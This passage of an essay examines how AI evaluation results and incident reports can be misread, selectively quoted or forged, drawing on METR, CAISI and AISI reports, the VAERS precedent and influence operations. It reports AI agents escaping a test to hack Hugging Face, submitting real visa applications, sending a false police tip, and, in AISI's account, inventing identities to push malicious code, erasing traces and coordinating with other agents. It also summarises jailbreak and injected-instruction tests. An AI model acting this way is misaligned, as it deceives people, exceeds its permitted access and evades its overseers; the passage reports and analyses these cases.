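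Confidentiality made Lavrov's claim much harder to answer. The Spiez Laboratory replied on Twitter the same day that only the OPCW could comment on it. The laboratory could add only that it had no doubt Porton Down had identified Novichok. Even Tsoy, a sympathetic reader, took this guarded reply as the Swiss laboratory's own declaration that the poison was Novichok, although the laboratory had vouched for Porton Down's work and had not mentioned any Swiss analysis.

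Two days later Russian media asked the laboratory's spokesman, Andreas Bucher, about the claim. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes Bucher as saying that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW bound it to confidentiality and that it could not "say or confirm or deny anything". The OPCW had already refused a Russian request to name the laboratories involved. Explaining the control sample would have confirmed that Spiez took part in the investigation.

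The OPCW's secretariat had a policy of not replying publicly to statements by member states, even critical ones. It preferred to clear up disputes at meetings of its Executive Council, and the next meeting was on 18 April. For four days, reporters had a detailed accusation from a foreign minister and no explanation from anyone who knew what the 3Q was. The explanation given then was incomplete. The OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work, so governments had to rely on a technical briefing from the head of the OPCW's own laboratory, Marc-Michael Blum. The next day the Russian foreign ministry was still expressing scepticism about the investigation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018).

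Laboratories that work on such cases face danger, and keeping their names secret offers some protection. On 13 April, the day before Lavrov's speech, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught trying to break into the OPCW's network from a car parked beside its headquarters. The officers had planned to travel to Spiez next.

AI evaluators also use controls. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave and then check whether their test catches the misbehavior. A line from the experiment's records, such as "the model hid its reasoning in 90% of runs", could be mistaken for a finding about a commercial product. The evaluator would know the innocent explanation but might need a developer's permission to give it.

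### METR's redacted evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, has the same weakness, although nobody is known to have exploited it. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. The report is best known for its finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and that "before" means March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks and gave 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested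 that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Someone could quote 1.1 to play down the finding or 2.9 to cause alarm, and truthfully credit METR in either case. Commentators have already described the result inaccurately, apparently without meaning to deceive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, kept the "wide uncertainty" but summarised the finding as one about capabilities in general, and presented METR's judgement of a range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, presented the same range as the factor by which the pace might accelerate further, apparently mistaking METR's uncertainty about the present for a forecast.

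Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from examining most of the key evidence about which figure to believe. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so the full text might not settle the question. By contrast, after its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR could say that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report.

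Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a hidden passage can matter. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had already passed two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording may have been true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

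British legislators have tried to see the missing evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report by 4 December. According to Faisal, the company could instead justify each redaction. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the cuts removed commercially sensitive information that could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

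Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, pointing out that a company can have good reason to withhold material from the public but not from a parliamentary committee. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

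Both sides have reasonable arguments. Evidence that would speed up other developers could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic mainly objects to publication, and Byrne no longer asks, in the second letter, for anything that would make the material public. White's letter includes no reason why a confidential reading would be unsafe, though a committee with many members and staff could leak the material.

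METR announced the redactions at the top of its report, and Anthropic acknowledged them and gave a reason, so none of this is disinformation. But a forger who claimed to have found the missing evidence could use METR's table to choose a believable topic, and METR might not be free to say what the real passage contained. Anthropic could deny the claim, but sceptics might not trust the company that had made the cuts unless it released the passage. Even then, some might still doubt it unless METR and Anthropic had committed to the full text beforehand in a way outsiders could check. If Byrne's committee had read the unredacted report in confidence, it could at least say whether the supposed extract was real.

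### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI, the American centre now called CAISSI, has published results from its evaluations of Chinese models, and the dispute is mostly about what those results mean. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them.

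When testers used a common "jailbreaking" technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, some of these agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Leaving out the jailbreaking and the simulation turns these findings into "DeepSeek obeys criminals" and "Chinese AI steals passwords".

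CAISI stated the conditions clearly, but the same press release carried a political message. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in it that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first phrase boastfully summarizes the benchmark results, while the second is advice about trade and security that no benchmark could establish, since a buyer might have good reasons to use a weaker model that runs on its own computers.

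Critics can also reasonably object to the method. A company that sells access to a model can add filters around it, while someone who downloads a model usually runs it without them, so differences in security scores may partly reflect how the testers ran each model. CAISI did include gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model, which partly answers this objection, but an average across American models can still hide the difference between hosted and downloadable ones. The cost comparison is also narrow. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but choosing another American model could change the result. Some benchmarks were private, which stops developers from training on the questions but also stops outsiders from checking them.

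CAISI's later reports were less sweeping. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate used a method, inspired by the scoring of school exams, that places models on a single scale according to which tasks they solve. On this scale, a gain of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

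The memorable figure of "eight months" combines nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. A copy of CAISI's text circulated online under the heading *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, although the finding was about the best Chinese model, not open models in general. CAISI's cost figures could support opposite headlines, because DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than the model CAISI compared it with, depending on the benchmark.

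British and American results can both be right even when they seem to conflict. In July, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported UK AISI's finding that the gap in hacking ability between open models and the best closed ones had shrunk during the year. UK AISI measured only hacking, in two open models it had picked as likely leaders in that field, while CAISI combined five fields. Advocates of tighter controls on Chinese models can quote AISI on the shrinking gap, while people who want to celebrate American technology can quote CAISI on the remaining one.

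That same month the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the institutes did not name. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the American models produced complete exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

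Kimi K3 completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The Wilson interval for that success rate runs from about 2% to 40%, so the test shows that the model can do it but not how reliably. The network also had no active defenders. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. This result could be reported as either "Chinese AI can hack companies" or "Chinese AI fails at hacking." Lutnick again presented it as proof of American leadership.

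Chinese state media had also been promoting the model. China Daily published *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) on 20 July, a few days before news of the joint result. A model can score high on some tests and low on hacking, so the headline could be accurate but one-sided. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3*, found that Chinese officials had embraced the model as evidence of home-grown innovation, while some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced.

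American claims that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by "distillation" (training a model on another model's output) were a separate matter. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for them. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain the model's weakness at hacking, linking a measured score to an unproven accusation. The score is not evidence that Moonshot copied anyone, and it should not be doubted just because the accusation is in doubt.

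An objection to method usually concerns something CAISI could change, such as the choice of American model or the filters around it, and a new test could show whether it matters. Propaganda depends less on test results. Lutnick would probably have drawn the same conclusion about foreign AI if the gap had been much narrower, and a state newspaper can always find a benchmark on which a Chinese model does well. There is no sign that either government falsified a number. CAISI's most serious problem is that its scores and Lutnick's slogans appear under the same letterhead, which gives foreign readers an easy excuse to reject both. Testing with AISI helps because Britain has less reason to advertise American models.

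### The tobacco strategy

A government or company can mislead people with true results by choosing which findings they see, even if it reports each finding with its conditions intact. American tobacco companies did this from the 1950s, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts the tobacco industry's response to evidence that smoking causes cancer, then models it mathematically. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The following year doctors showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. The heads of six tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and decided to use science to counter the evidence. In 1954 they set up a research committee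 under a respected geneticist, C. C. Little. Although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks, they sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed the studies favourable to smoking.

Some of the research the tobacco industry supported was excellent. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry supported this research because every other proven cause of lung cancer made it easier to cast doubt on the role of cigarettes.

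The strategy's effect is hard to judge from history alone, because smoking was already popular and the companies also gave money to politicians. A model can run the same events with and without a propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues imagine scientists choosing between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief in B, and those who think B is probably better test it on a fixed number of patients in every round. They share the results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone revises their beliefs.

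They revise them using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose that B works 60% of the time if it is the better treatment and 40% of the time if it is the worse one. A success is then 1.5 times as likely if B is better, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if B is worse. After each study, the odds that B is better therefore change as follows:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

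The policymakers in the model do no research. They start out sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and follow the same rule. The propagandist sees every study and shows all the policymakers only those in which B failed more often than it succeeded. Those studies are genuine, and the scientists who did them were honest and competent.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 40% chance that B is better, which is odds of 2 to 3. The minister then hears of a study in which B worked for six patients out of ten. Two more successes than failures multiplies the odds by 2.25, which raises the minister's belief in B to 60%. The propagandist then sends two genuine studies in which B worked for only four patients out of ten. Each divides the odds by 2.25, so the minister's belief drops to about 23%. B is in fact better, so the minister is now further from the truth than at the start, despite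 reasoning correctly from every study received.

The propagandist depends on studies that mislead by chance. If B works 60% of the time, a study of ten patients has about a 17% chance of showing fewer than five successes, so twenty scientists testing B would produce about three misleading studies per round. With 100 patients per study, the chance of fewer than 50 successes is less than 2%, and the same twenty scientists would produce about one misleading study every three rounds.

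These figures also show that, with ten-patient studies, the minister needs to hear directly from at least five of the twenty scientists to drift, on average, towards the right answer rather than the wrong one. The misleading studies together contain an average of about nine more failures than successes per round, while each scientist who reports directly to the minister supplies an average of two more successes than failures. With studies of 100 patients, one scientist is more than enough.

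Weatherall and colleagues ran simulations with between 4 and 50 scientists and a wide range of study sizes. In many simulations, the scientists all became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the studies were larger and when the difference between the treatments was greater. They often did worse when more scientists were added but they kept listening to the same number, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more to choose from. When the propagandist was winning, a long scientific debate also did harm, because every round supplied more misleading results.

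The propagandist can instead pay for new studies and publish only the helpful ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. If B works for 60% of patients and the propagandist can afford to treat 1,000, a single large study would almost certainly favour B, but a thousand studies of one patient each would produce about 400 failures. Publishing only those could make it look as if B never worked. Sharing other people's unlucky results is often even more effective, because it costs little and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry research. Inventing data is more likely to be exposed and may achieve less.

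Honest journalists can do some of the same damage. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial subjects, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime for its science. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one study for B and one against it in each round. The policymakers still move towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random, and never faster.

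The model has important limits. Its policymakers never notice that one source sends only bad news, whereas a real official might start to discount that source. They can also count a study twice if both the scientist and the propagandist report it. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, particularly against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Weatherall and colleagues also left out runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer. They acknowledge that a model alone cannot prove that this happened with tobacco, and they base their argument on both the model and the historical record.

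AI testing differs from the science in the model in ways that could help either side. Only a few institutes test the most advanced AI systems, so a minister could hear from all of them directly, and an AI system can often repeat a task hundreds of times for less than the cost of a small medical trial. But many tests of long and expensive tasks still involve only a few attempts, as with Kimi K3's ten tries at the simulated network. The scientists in the model keep repeating one experiment, while AI evaluators vary the prompt, the safeguards and the version of the AI system. A propagandist can therefore choose the conditions that give the most useful answer, as well as wait for an unlucky run.

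## False reports of AI incidents

An incident report is an account of harm or dangerous behaviour by an AI system, filed with a company, a regulator or a public database. Evaluators design their own tests and know who ran them, but incident reports often come from strangers and describe events that the recipient did not see. They are also easy to invent, because a false report may need only a date and a paragraph of text, without the plausible tables and methods that a forged evaluation needs.

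There is no well-known case of anyone flooding an AI incident channel with false reports, but vaccine regulators and software developers have dealt with unreliable reports for years.

### Where people report incidents

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors review the submissions and link each entry to published reports, usually news stories. They word the entries cautiously. In one title, they wrote that a Californian police officer "reportedly" used a number-plate reader system to track a woman, even though the officer had pleaded guilty to illegally searching police databases. But the editors depend heavily on journalists' checks. If Platformer had believed the food delivery hoaxer's paper and published it, the false story could have entered the database citing a respectable source.

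The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise and classify them. A typical entry, *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, describes a Kremlin-linked firm that created thousands of fake websites to influence search engines and chatbots. The entry's summary and its reason for counting the event as an incident are both labelled AI-generated, and a disclaimer warns readers not to present the information as the OECD's official view. Fake websites could also mislead a monitor that processes news automatically, though there is no sign that this firm tried to do so.

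Governments have also set up reporting channels. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days normally and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Members of the public can also report incidents. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, a report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, but it need not include evidence or the sender's name. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs the public and developers to the same confidential portal and does not explain how officials check what they receive. Confidentiality stops the portal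 from spreading a false report, but the person who filed it could still truthfully tell journalists that the state had received a report of a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but define incidents essentially as California does. Fischer and Presta argue that none of the AI breakouts so far has clearly met that definition. In the best-known breakout, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said even this was below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

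The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have had to report the breach, because it caused no deaths, injuries or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

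All these laws focus on developers, who are easy to identify and question. Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's rules. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models can power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Large AI companies might not notice such a worm, so the first reports would probably come from its victims. That is a strong reason to let the public file reports, although checking thousands of strangers is much harder than checking a few companies.

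### Washington's rules of October 2026

In September, the Trump administration's new plan for overseeing advanced AI models included no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models caused before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

The policy changed quickly after an accident at Anthropic. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

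Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

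On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. Actions that an attacker directs, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The guidance also covers near-misses and advises companies to give outsiders affected by an incident a way to report it.

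Under this definition, an investigator has to establish both what the agent did and who instructed it. Someone who wanted to cause alarm could secretly tell an agent to attack a system and then report that it had acted on its own. The damage would be real and most of the logs would be genuine. The agencies' advice to keep tamper-resistant logs would help only if the agent ran on the systems of a company that followed that advice.

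AI systems can also send false reports without any person trying to deceive anyone. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. An agent that can fill in a police form or a visa application could presumably fill in an incident report.

### The vaccine precedent

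The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has dealt with these problems since 1990. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run it. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it, and doctors must report some events.

VAERS accepts unverified reports because its purpose is to notice rare side effects early. A doctor who sees one patient with an unusual blood clot cannot know whether a vaccine caused it, and would probably stay silent if the system required proof. Officials look for clusters among the reports and investigate them using better data. In April 2021, six reports of an unusual type of clot among nearly seven million recipients of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine were enough for regulators to recommend a pause, and later research confirmed the link.

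This openness lets absurd reports in. In the 2000s an American doctor, James Laidler, tested the system by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report. A staff member later contacted Laidler, who agreed to have it deleted. People with a stake in the numbers can also distort them without inventing anything. In 2006 Michael Goodman and James Nordin found that many VAERS reports linking vaccines to autism were connected with lawsuits, so a rise in such reports might have reflected lawyers' activity.

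The way people used honest reports during the pandemic damaged public understanding more than pranks and lawsuits did. Anyone can search the VAERS data, so campaigners and broadcasters could present its totals as counts of vaccine injuries. In May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. The figure came from VAERS, and the deaths did follow vaccination, but many viewers would have understood him to mean that the vaccines caused them.

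The figure proved little, because thousands of people would have died soon after vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless. By then about 145 million Americans had received at least one dose. Slightly under 1% of Americans die in an ordinary year, so at the usual rate more than 20,000 of those vaccinated would have died within a week of their first dose. The true number of coincidental deaths was probably lower, because dying people are less likely to get vaccinated. Providers also had to report deaths after Covid-19 vaccination whatever the apparent cause, which pushed the count up further.

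The CDC and FDA responded by explaining these limits and putting a disclaimer in front of the search page. They also examined death certificates, autopsies and medical records, and compared vaccinated people with others using a separate system based on large health care providers' records. They could use this comparison, but not the raw counts, to determine whether vaccinated people were dying more often than expected. But the disclaimer on the CDC's website did not reach people who saw the numbers on television, and many continued to cite them.

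Later the misuse of VAERS became harder to blame on outsiders. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, told staff in a memo that Covid-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. He relied on an internal review of VAERS death reports but did not release the case details, so other doctors could not check the conclusion.

AI incident counts are even harder to interpret. Vaccine researchers know roughly how many doses people received and how many deaths to expect, but nobody knows how many tasks AI agents carry out or what a normal rate of incidents would be. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* cited the OECD's monitor as evidence that AI incidents appeared to be surging, up almost 50% between April and October 2025. The rise may be real, but the monitor gathers news coverage, so the count could also rise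 because journalists had become more interested in AI. A supply of false stories would raise it too.

Low incident counts can also mislead. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services must start reporting to the legislature on 1 January 2027 about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the total is close to zero, opponents of regulation could present it as proof that AI is safe, even though it would exclude the Hugging Face breach.

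### Floods of reports

False reports may help an attacker even if nobody believes them, because enough of them can take up the time of the people who investigate real ones.

False reports caused a similar problem for curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying a "bug bounty", a reward for anyone who found a security flaw, and by the end it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Then people began using language models to write reports in the hope of an easy payment. Many of these reports described, in confident technical prose, flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, wrote in 2025 that three or four members of a seven-person security team would look at each report, for between half an hour and three hours. The share of reports that described a real flaw fell from above 15% in earlier years to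 below 5% in 2025. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026.

Few of these people were trying to harm curl, and many may have believed what their chatbot told them. Removing the reward made sense because money was the main attraction, but it would not discourage someone who wanted to waste the team's time. In 2025, however, a researcher who used AI tools carefully sent curl a long list of suspected faults that led to about 50 fixes. By spring 2026 Stenberg was getting fewer worthless reports and many more good ones, though the good ones also took time to handle. A rule against AI-written reports would now exclude a lot of valuable work.

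To see what a deliberate flood of false reports could do to an incident office, suppose the office normally receives 50 reports of real incidents and 150 honest but mistaken ones each month. A quick screening passes 90% of the real reports and 10% of the rest. Investigators therefore get 45 real reports and 15 mistaken ones, so 75% of their cases are real. These 60 cases are all they have time for each month.

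Now someone adds 2,000 false reports a month. The screening rejects 90% of them, but the other 200 get through. The investigators then have 260 reports to choose from, of which 45, or about 17%, are real. If they choose 60 at random, they can expect to find about 10 real incidents instead of 45. The office therefore misses about 35 real incidents that it would have found, even though the screening is as accurate as before.

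With F false reports a month, the expected number of real incidents found is:

60 × 45 / (60 + 0.1F)

Even 600 false reports would halve the number. To handle 2,000 and still investigate every report that passed screening, the office would have to reject about 99.3% of the mistaken and false reports, up from 90%, without rejecting any more of the real ones.

An actual office would do better than this in some ways, because its staff would not choose at random and could discard near-identical reports as a batch. They could also use AI to screen. But a language model can easily vary the wording of false reports, and someone who learned what the screeners looked for could get more than 10% through. Tired investigators might also start to assume that every strange report is false, which would lower the 90%.

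### A true report that sounded like a hoax

One of the strangest stories about AI in 2026 was true, so it would have been a mistake to assume that strange stories were false. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that invented human identities during a hacking test in July and used them to deceive real people.

AISI gave several models a challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the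 same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

A sensible reader might have dismissed this account as science fiction if it had appeared as an anonymous post. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the British government did not make AISI's staff available for comment, so reporters could not easily question the people involved.

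The report was nevertheless much easier to check than most because outsiders could compare its details with their own records. AISI gave the dates, 25 to 28 July, and named the models, so Anthropic and OpenAI could look for the same activity. The agent's attempts took place on GitHub, a public website run by another company, and AISI says GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. At least two people outside the institute also came across the code: the maintainer who rejected it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious and opened it in a secure environment. GitHub's records are stronger evidence than these witnesses, because a forger could invent witnesses but could not make GitHub's records match the story.

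AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% figure is more alarming than 10 in 122, but it is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's normal rate of deception, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Later agents reused that agent's accounts, so the runs were not independent.

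Some of the confirmation is weaker than it looks. The public knows GitHub's view only through AISI. The two organisations also removed material the agent had left behind, which was responsible but took away evidence that outsiders could have examined. AISI planned a review by METR but had not settled the review's scope when it published the report. It also admitted it did not know when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding the intended limits.

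Press summaries blurred these points. Semafor wrote that the agents "were doing what was asked of them" because the test concerned hacking. AISI called the behaviour unsanctioned and said nobody had told the agents to deceive, though it conceded that nobody had forbidden deception.

A true report can also look false because of the way it arrives. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month after finding that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. An official reading an unexpected email about an AI breaking into a government website could reasonably have suspected a prank. OpenAI later apologised for how it had handled the breach. Naming a contact on each side would have avoided the problem and taken almost no effort.

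### Remedies and whistleblowers

Penalties for false filing are the simplest remedy to write into law and probably the least useful against a serious attacker. Knowingly filing a false VAERS report is already a federal offence, but a similar penalty for AI incident reports would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. It might also discourage an engineer at an AI company who has seen only part of an incident and fears that the company's lawyers will call the report a lie. Any penalty should therefore apply only to people who knew their report was false.

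GovAI recommends experimenting with "safe harbour" arrangements that give companies some legal protection for candid, early reporting. Hoefer explains that a company might otherwise hold back because a frank account of what its engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

Identity checks would do more to stop a flood of false reports, because it is harder to invent 2,000 convincing people than 2,000 reports, but they would not prove that any report is true. They would also discourage the people whose information is hardest to get elsewhere. Only a handful of employees may know about an incident involving an unreleased model, and each could lose their job for reporting it. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation, but those who doubt that the protection will work may prefer to stay anonymous.

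An office could instead accept anonymous reports but investigate signed ones first. Suppose that in the earlier example 30 of the 50 real reports and 50 of the 150 mistaken ones are signed, and that all the false ones are anonymous. After screening, the investigators have 32 signed reports, 27 of them real, and time for 28 of the 228 anonymous ones. They can expect to find about 29 real incidents, nearly three times as many as when they chose at random. But only two of those would come from the 20 real anonymous reports, compared with 18 before the flood of false reports, so most anonymous whistleblowers' reports would go uninvestigated.

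Delaying publication gives investigators time to check a report before newspapers repeat it, but it also helps companies that want to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A better rule would be to warn the people affected privately at once and set a firm deadline for telling the public.

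The most promising remedy is to accept reports from anyone but label each one by how far it has been verified. An office could mark reports as received, supported by independent records, or investigated, and publish a separate total for each label. Someone could still quote the largest total, as Carlson did with VAERS, but journalists could easily find the confirmed figure beside it.

The labels should depend on evidence, not on the sender's name. If someone had anonymously sent AISI a link in July to the malicious code on GitHub, its staff could have checked it in minutes. An office that looked for such details first, even in unsigned reports, could find some of the whistleblowers it would reject if it checked identities. It would still miss those who know about an incident inside a company but cannot safely copy proof of it.

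## Invented accounts, news sites and research institutes

People give more weight to a claim when it comes from someone with a job, a history and a body of work, so an influence operation can invent such a person. The simplest invention is a sockpuppet, an online account run under a false identity, but some operators create fake news sites or research institutes.

Small and large operations use a similar method. The operators pick a name and a reason to care about the issue, such as being a worker or a mother. They build a history by posting harmless material or copying other people's work, then join an existing argument among real people. Finally, they try to get a real person or publication to repeat their claim, because the audience will then judge it by that source's reputation. In the Iranian campaign OpenAI exposed alongside Dark Clark, the operators wrote as seven invented journalists,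 and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of their articles, according to Antoniuk.

### Two Chinese networks

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts, both probably operated from China.

OpenAI called one operation "Data Center Bandwagon". It thinks the operators belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote prompts in Chinese asking for English comments, written as if by Americans of various backgrounds, saying that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They also requested comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on reporting in a genuine regional newspaper. Accounts on X that appeared to be fake posted the comments and comics next to links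 to real news stories.

Many Americans were already making the same complaint, and the operators used real reporting to support it. They mainly deceived readers about who was speaking. A work report they asked ChatGPT to polish recommended giving Facebook accounts believable daily lives and mixing lifestyle posts with commentary, so that the accounts would last.

The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate technology. The operators specified that the cartoons show President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The operators' prompts used the vocabulary of China's police and security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

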